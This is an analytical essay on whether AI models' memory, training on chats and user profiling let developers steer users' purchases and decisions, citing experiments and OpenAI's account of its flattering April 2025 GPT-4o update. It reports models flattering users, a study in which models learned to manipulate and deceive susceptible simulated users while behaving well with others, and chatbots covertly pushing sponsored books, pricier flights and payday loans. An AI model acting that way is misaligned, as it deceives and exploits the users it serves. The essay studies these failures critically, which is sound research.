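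Participants then tried to rewrite the comments to prevent the inference and succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Most rephrased the sentence but left the clue in place. In one comment, the word "MBA" revealed the writer's degree. One participant changed it to "my degree" and succeeded, while another cut "career-wise" but kept "MBA".

The comments were artificial and about strangers, and people may be better judges of their own messages. But the result weakens the view that users knowingly trade their data for advice.

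### Training changes the answers everyone gets

What a developer learns from a user's chats can affect her choices only if it reaches her again in some form. Training returns it to her as part of a model that everyone uses.

The developer first selects chats and filters them, for example by removing personal details. It can then train the model to imitate good answers. It can also use people's ratings as a reward signal, a score used in training. The model writes replies, and the training program scores them and makes small adjustments so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely.

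In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, went badly wrong. OpenAI later explained that it had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself (quoted in Willison, 2025). One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's conclusion that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping such behaviour in check.

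Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the main training signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Developers can therefore train a model to flatter without intending to, by giving slightly too much weight to what people like in the moment.

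OpenAI's checks missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that testers had instructions to check tone and style but not explicitly to look for flattery. Some of them felt the model was slightly "off", but the company released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, in which some people get the new version and others the old one. Those tests had the same weakness as the new signal, since both measured whether people liked the answers straight away.

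On 28 April, three days after the release, OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It could restore the old model for everyone at once, without finding the ratings that had caused the problem.

If the mattress buyer had been using ChatGPT that week, the model might have praised a rash plan to spend her savings. Her own ratings would have had almost no effect on this, and refusing to let OpenAI train on her chats would not have prevented it. The episode supports the claim that records of what users like can change how an assistant treats them, but not that OpenAI meant to take control of anyone's choices. The episode also lost the company users' goodwill.

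### Training can still single people out

GPT-4o's flattery was general, but a shared model can treat users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to win good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to these tactics, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

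This makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none with a susceptible user (0.98^50). Average satisfaction would also look fine, because the manipulated users give good ratings.

One model served all the users, so any difference in treatment had to come from the model's input in each case. The model needed no permanent file on anyone. A model trained this way might treat the mattress buyer as susceptible just because she writes like people who are, even if she has turned off memory and never allowed training. However, the users were simulated, and developers combine ratings with other reward signals that are supposed to prevent this, as OpenAI's primary signal did before April 2025. The experiment shows what can happen when user feedback has too much influence, but doesn't estimate how often it does.

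Training alone is a poor way to steer a particular person over time. Unless the model has memorised something about a user, it can't connect her sleeping badly in week one with her wanting a mattress in week three. A developer also can't easily use training to favour or harm her without changing the model for many others.

### Memory changes one person's answers

Memory makes that connection, because the model receives stored notes about her along with each new question. When OpenAI launched memory in 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system introduced in June 2026, in which a background process goes through many past chats, writes a summary and updates it over time. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went.

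An example from OpenAI shows how much memory can change an answer. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a user a tourist's itinerary for Singapore, with hawker centres and a choice between a nature day and the beach. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife photography and air conditioning, advises against Sentosa, the beach resort, and ranks hawker centres low because the user dislikes cramped seating. ChatGPT never asked about those preferences in that chat. Using them presumably improves the answer, but it also affects which options the user hears about first and which the assistant argues against.

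Users seldom choose what goes into these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found that users had asked for only 4% of them. The study detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so it would have missed subtler requests. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which also allowed for spelling mistakes and searched in several languages, likewise found that more than 95% of entries had no explicit request behind them.

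About half of the ChatGPT memory entries that Dash and colleagues studied contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in major career decisions. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless asked. Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had said.

A memory entry can be faithful to the conversation and still mislead. Zaman and Hoque found that memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting traits. If the mattress buyer's question about waking at night became "has insomnia", later answers about work or travel could treat a bad fortnight as a permanent condition. Both studies used records from before the June 2026 system, which revises notes over time and might correct some of these mistakes. The new system also relies even less on users asking it to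 remember things.

Memory therefore gives an assistant the means to tailor an argument to one person, which training does not. The buyer's notes affect nobody else's answers, and she can edit or delete them, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains. The notes also don't affect the answers she gets from another assistant, and they don't give the assistant a motive. The same note about $400 could lead the assistant to warn her against an expensive mattress or to suggest monthly payments.

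### Profiling chooses what she sees

Developers can also use her chats to decide which ads, posts or offers to show her. Her profile might store topics such as "sleep" and "saving money", with a score for how recent or strong each interest seems, and the ad system would then match ads to them. If the profile held embeddings instead of named topics, she might not find a readable label even if she could open it.

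Profiles can forecast what people will do as well as describe their interests. Monteiro and colleagues point to recent research systems that observe people's activity and use inferences from it to predict their next actions and goals. These systems are closer to Zuboff's prediction products than personality tests are.

A system that knows a user's personality traits can't necessarily use them well. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tested how well language models adapted their manner to a user's personality, with two other models as judges. When the models had to infer the trait from the conversation, they improved only about 40% as much as when they were told it. Even when told, they hardly adapted to introverted or emotionally stable users. A system that tried to persuade the mattress buyer by matching her temperament might therefore have little effect if she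 is calm and quiet.

A profile can affect what a user sees outside the conversation, as when a chat about hiking with Meta's assistant changes what someone sees on Instagram. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could also use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. A woman who writes software might miss an offer because a program wrongly inferred that she was a man, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

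If the developer keeps ads separate from the assistant's answers, as OpenAI says it does, a profile used only for ads cannot change what the assistant tells a user who is shopping for a mattress. The shops still sell the same mattresses, and if the profile wrongly lists her as rich, she can ignore the ads for luxury ones.

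## Does knowing the user change what the user chooses?

Suppose the mattress buyer takes her assistant's recommendation and buys a mattress she would not have picked by herself. The assistant may have used data it remembered about her, her budget and her bad nights, to find an argument that would work on her. The company running the assistant may have told it to favour one brand. Or she may have handed the decision over by asking what to buy and taking the answer.

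In step 4, where firms go from forecasting behaviour to changing it, Zuboff treats the data and the wish to sell as one cause. They need separate tests because their remedies differ. Deleting a user's chats would not remove an instruction to favour a brand, and a ban on paid recommendations would not help someone who lets an assistant decide everything.

### A bookshop with a hidden sponsor

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from 5,495 Kindle titles, and promised to send them the book they chose. The researchers' software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling the participants.

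One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the mildest version, the chatbot listed the sponsored book first and used the catalogue's own description. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One version told it to keep quiet about this, another warned participants and showed a "Sponsored" label, and the third also told the chatbot to be subtle.

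The last column of the table measures how well people spotted the promotion. It gives the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias are scored as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
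| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who used the search page did not choose a sponsored book reliably more often than the 20% expected from random choice. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no reliable difference either. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to about 39 percentage points above the search page's share, and the five models did not differ reliably from one another.

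The chatbots seem to have known only what each person typed while shopping. Participants had answered questions beforehand about their age, education, reading habits and attitudes to AI, but Salvi and colleagues print the instructions that each chatbot received, and these contain none of the answers. They describe the task, the tools for searching the catalogue and the sales tactics. The large effect of the instruction to persuade therefore seems not to have required a stored history or a profile.

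The chatbots told to persuade did use what people typed. They linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than they did other books. These tastes are personal data too, but the reader had supplied them a minute earlier to get a good suggestion, so deleting old conversations would not have kept them from the chatbot.

### How the chatbots sold the books

The chatbots praised sponsored books effusively 96 percentage points more often than other books and wrote about 67 more words on them. This praise had no measurable link with whether readers chose a sponsored book, perhaps because it varied so little. Readers chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot had attached warnings to the other books or described them in flat phrases that gave no reason to want them. The rate of sponsored choices was 21 percentage points higher when warnings were applied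 entirely one-sidedly than when the books were treated equally. The corresponding difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the reader's tastes.

These figures are only associations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have used more of them on people who were already easy to persuade. Still, they fit the worry that a law against deception would miss a good deal of steering, since a chatbot can also influence a choice by describing the alternatives without enthusiasm. Plainly false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare, and only 3 percentage points more common than for other books.

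Salvi and colleagues predicted that the warning and the label would reduce persuasion. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, but the margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so labels may help somewhat or not at all. They suggest that people noticed the label but did not discount the chatbot's arguments. A few chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. These results are relevant to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, where a user knowingly talks to a business's own agent, although the source of the advice is more obvious there than in a general bookshop.

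In the unlabelled versions, only 22.3% of people who used the openly pushy chatbot and 14.6% of those who used the subtle one reported any bias. But the people who did notice bias were good at identifying which books the chatbot had favoured, and 80.1% of their answers about the pushy version were right.

### Did the readers mind?

Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a person loses nothing by following advice if she ends up acting on her own values. Salvi's team had a rough test of this. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, so people whom a chatbot had persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as people who had found theirs on the search page. Most of those who kept their book still did so when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored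 and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and hardly at all with the search page.

That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was unlikely to find much harm. The sponsored books were a random fifth of a catalogue drawn from lists of readers' favourites, so on average they were as good as the others. A company that pays for promotion may be selling something worse or more expensive. Participants also had little at stake. Most preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot nearly everyone took $2. It probably takes little to move a reader from one good novel to another when neither is worth $2 to her. The mattress buyer, with $400 and a bad back, has more reason to check and more to lose if she doesn't.

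### Dearer flights and a request for a table

Wu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play assistants on a travel site that had agreements with certain airlines. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the assistant sees a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700 at similar times.

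The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight in 47% of trials on average and the two OpenAI models in 53%, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. These rates depend on the grader. When Maier and colleagues had three different models grade the same replies from the open-weight group, the share counted as sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%. No human travellers took part, so the figures measure what the assistants recommend, not what people would buy.

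The researchers then added a short sentence to the user's message. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one, the open-weight models' rate fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell to zero. The paper's title credits the table, but the user had also told the assistant to pick the cheapest flight, which in this experiment was never the sponsored one. With that rule and no table, the rate fell to 2.4% in the open-weight models and 6.5% in the OpenAI models. Most of the drop probably came from the user specifying what "best" meant. When the user instead asked the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser, which doesn't define "best", the open-weight models' rate was still 20%.

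This protects a traveller who only cares about price. The mattress buyer can't as easily turn her stiff back into a rule. A table might still help her, because it makes the assistant list the same details for every mattress, and the bookshop chatbots seem to have succeeded in good part by describing rival products flatly. Neither experiment tested a table on people. She would also have to think to ask for one, and most readers in the bookshop experiment suspected nothing.

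Instructions from the operator's side did less. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%.

### One fact about the user

Maier and colleagues also used the flight experiment to test what an assistant does with personal data. They kept the sponsorship in place and varied the user's wealth and the commission the site would earn. They ran this part only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now an old model.

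| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Each figure is the share of trials in which the model recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight. The commission had little effect. The user's wealth changed the rate by nearly 80 percentage points, so a single fact about the user had a larger effect here than any of the persuasion instructions had in the bookshop. This protected the poorer user, to whom the model recommended the expensive flight less often. On this evidence, the mattress buyer would be better off if the assistant remembered her $400.

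Another part of the same study points the other way. Here the assistant was told to promote sponsors, including payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted a reply as promotion if it named a lender or a payday loan, even unfavourably. They read 30 replies and estimated the resulting error at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that estimate, but even a 10% error would leave the rate very high. The study did not test a financially comfortable user, so it can't show whether distress made the models more likely to promote a lender, but they did so in nearly every trial with a distressed user.

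Whether knowledge about a user works for or against her therefore seems to depend on what the assistant is selling. For example, a poor user is unlikely to buy an expensive flight but is a good prospect for a loan.

### Do personal facts make an argument stronger?

Advertisers hope that an assistant that knows a user can persuade her more effectively, as well as match her with suitable products. The evidence that it can persuade her more effectively is mixed, and the two best-known experiments seem to contradict each other.

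In a debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and others (2025), GPT-4 argued with people about political and social questions. When it had personal facts about its opponent, it out-persuaded human debaters by a factor of roughly 1.8, according to Maier and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) then studied political persuasion with about 77,000 participants. They used three methods, including special training, to get models to tailor arguments to people's demographic details or starting opinions. According to Akbulut and colleagues, tailoring had a small effect compared with how the developers had trained the model and what style of argument it was told to use.

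Two further experiments from 2026 tested the question outside politics. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (*Personalized to Persuade*, 2026) invented a city called Harborview that was planning flood barriers, so none of their 407 British participants could already have an opinion about it. Participants read experts' advice to set aside a budget for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. Its counterarguments were the same for everyone. For half the participants, it explained them with analogies from the person's own job, studies or hobbies, and for half, it used a warm tone with praise and emojis.

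The plain, neutral assistant did most to weaken people's confidence in the experts. Personal analogies alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and so did warmth alone. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after hearing the assistant's one-sided argument, and neither the analogies nor the tone made a detectable difference. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so some of those people might have changed their minds anyway.

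Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested short written appeals for charities. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, participants read six appeals and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion, some were generic, and some were tailored to a quite different person. The first experiment found a penalty for tailoring to the wrong person, and the second found a gain from tailoring. Programs that guess people's traits are often wrong, so a developer that mistakes a woman for a man may do worse with her than if it had guessed nothing. In both experiments, appeals written by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than human-written ones, whether or not they were tailored.

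### Five days with an assistant that knows you

A single conversation may be too short for a model's knowledge of the user to matter. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on topics such as setting boundaries or showing affection. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, much as a product with memory does. A second group's model received a profile of the participant based on a long questionnaire. The control group's model started fresh each day.

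Participants rated the informed models as much more personal, but this changed little else. All three groups felt closer to the model as the days passed, and at the same rate. The models' knowledge of the user did not make people regret what they had shared, find the model creepier or doubt their own abilities.

After the first day, people with an informed model were less inclined to follow its advice than the control group, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that people were resisting a model that had too much information about them. The wording of the instructions on how to personalise may also explain the result, because the memory group's model had the same instructions but no memories yet. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, fastest among people whose model had the questionnaire.

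On the last day, participants also had to think of unusual uses for a household object, and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The model offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People with an informed model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. Those whose model had memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions, on average, than the control group. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. Even if the result holds up, accepting more good suggestions hardly means that people lost control of their choices.

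Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more about themselves, which a developer would like. The number of personal details that participants revealed per conversation grew every day in all groups, but it grew faster in the memory group, although those participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate. They revealed 3.3 details on average, compared with 3.0 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

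The models in this trial had data about users but nothing to sell, and knowing a person for a few days gave them little extra influence over that person. Salvi's bookshop experiment found a large effect when the assistant had a motive to sell but no stored data about the user.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. Some tested a model that had personal facts about the user against human debaters, while others tested it against the same model without those facts. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the facts. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues that shows how easy it is to confuse a chatbot's overall persuasiveness with the effect of tailoring. In the first three, every chatbot tailored its answers, and a later analysis identified tailoring as the most effective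 strategy. In the fourth, the researchers added a group whose chatbot did not tailor its answers, and found no significant difference.

The generic model is also persuasive without personal data. In Harborview, a plain argument changed the minds of more than half of those who had sided with the experts, which left less for personalization to add. Personalization can also make an argument less effective. The answers with analogies were about 21 words longer, and the extra words contained no information about floods. Prior opinions matter too, since in the 2025 debates personal facts helped on questions where people held weak or moderate views but not where they felt strongly.

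"Personalisation" covers different things in these studies. Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old nurse lets a model mention hospitals, but it doesn't reveal what would change her mind about a budget. Yazan's team cite a study in which explanations that matched people's criteria for a decision raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. Matz and colleagues (2024), whom Akbulut and colleagues discuss, matched single messages, not conversations, to people's personality or political outlook and found larger effects, including on what people were willing to pay.

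The mattress buyer's record differs from these because it holds a plan, a price limit and the hour at which she lies awake. An assistant could use those facts to choose which mattress to mention, whether to bring up monthly payments and when to raise the subject, without arguing any better. Political experiments can't detect that, because a participant arguing about taxes isn't about to buy anything and the researchers choose the topic and the time. The evidence that personal facts add little is therefore fairly solid for arguments, but it hardly applies to offers and timing. In the flight experiment, one fact about money moved the recommendation by almost 80 points, which suggests that personal data would matter for offers and timing.

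### When users hand the decision over

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Some people asked the assistant to judge for them and then did what it said, although Claude carries no ads and the conversations had no sponsor.

The most common severe risk was that a user would come away with false beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Less often, there was a severe risk that the user would adopt the assistant's moral judgments, or would let it decide or write something that expressed the user's values. Each of these two risks occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

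Risk varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and roughly 5% for those about health or about society and culture. The mattress buyer's question about waking at three in the morning belongs with the riskier subjects, though her question about mattresses probably doesn't.

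Users usually began these exchanges by asking "what should I do" or "write this for me", and accepted the result with a word like "perfect". They rarely pushed back. The most common pattern for actions was for the assistant to write a complete message for the user to send. In some romantic conversations, it also advised how many hours to wait before sending it. However, Landes and colleagues (2026), in another study that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, found that people were much less likely to take an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

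Clear signs of actual harm were much rarer than the risk of it. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) contained evidence that a user had acted against her own values, typically by sending a message that she then regretted. In about 720 (0.048%), a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often to have acted on it. The researchers found no case in which a user had visibly adopted a moral judgement that was not her own. These are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant. For an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, the team's illustrative figure, 0.018% would be 18,000.

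Users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the advice and showed regret, but above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. This is a problem for any developer that trains on ratings, as OpenAI found with its flattering update of April 2025. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model of users' preferences of the sort developers use in training, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

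In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the risky ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have trusted newer models more, people may have become more willing to confide, or the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

All of this comes from one company's product and from software that rated the conversations. The software's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time, which is good for a broad picture but less good for counting very rare events. Because the software rated each conversation separately, the results can't show whether a user had deferred to Claude for months, or whether she deferred more when Claude had access to her history.

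Stored data could matter a great deal if a developer used it to find the users who are easiest to influence. Risk and harm both rose with four features of the user: treating the assistant as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. A developer could recognise all four from its records. Once it found someone who already does what the assistant says, it would not need to tailor an argument to her. Sharma and colleagues have no evidence that any developer does this, but if one did, it would gain by using personal data to choose whom to influence, and experiments that recruit people at random and average over them would mostly miss that effect.

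### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied both what the assistant knew about a person's past and whether it had instructions to promote something. Salvi and colleagues name the combination themselves as a reason why a real advertiser might do better than their chatbots. Laid out as a grid, with the share choosing a sponsored product where there is one, the evidence looks like this:

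| | No instruction to persuade | Instruction to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant knows only the current chat | 26.8% (Salvi and colleagues, neutral chatbot) | 61.2% (Salvi and colleagues) |
| Assistant also knows the user's history | Little change in how people take advice, with nothing on sale (Akbulut and colleagues) | No result |

Zuboff's argument concerns the empty cell. To fill it, researchers would recruit people who have used an assistant for months and are willing to share their chat histories, and have them shop for something that costs a few hundred dollars of their own money. Before shopping, participants would write down what they wanted and the most they would spend. The researchers would randomly give half the assistants access to the history and, independently, instruct half to promote certain products. They could then see whether access to the history made the promotion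 more effective and whether people bought something that met their own description. A month later, they would check who had returned their purchase.

Suppose the instruction alone led 60% of buyers to choose a sponsored product. If adding their history left the share at 60%, the data would have made no difference, and any concern about steering should be about the instruction. If the share rose to 75%, the developer's records would have led more people to choose the product. The share could also fall if the history showed the assistant that buyers could not afford the product, as with the traveller who had $500. The experiment would need all four groups to show whether the history makes people follow any advice more readily or helps only when the assistant is selling.

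An experiment would have to be large to detect a small effect. Researchers need about 350 people in each group, a little fewer than Salvi's team had, to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points from 61%. For a rise of 3 points, they need around 4,100. If personal history adds as little to selling as it seems to add to political argument, an experiment the size of the bookshop one would probably detect no effect. A 3-point rise across hundreds of millions of users would still mean a great many additional purchases.

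Outsiders could run a small version of this test with volunteers who export their own chats. Eighteen ChatGPT users did so to see what a program could infer about them. Developers could run the full test at any time, because they hold the chat histories, write the assistant's instructions and, where advertisers report sales, learn what users went on to buy.
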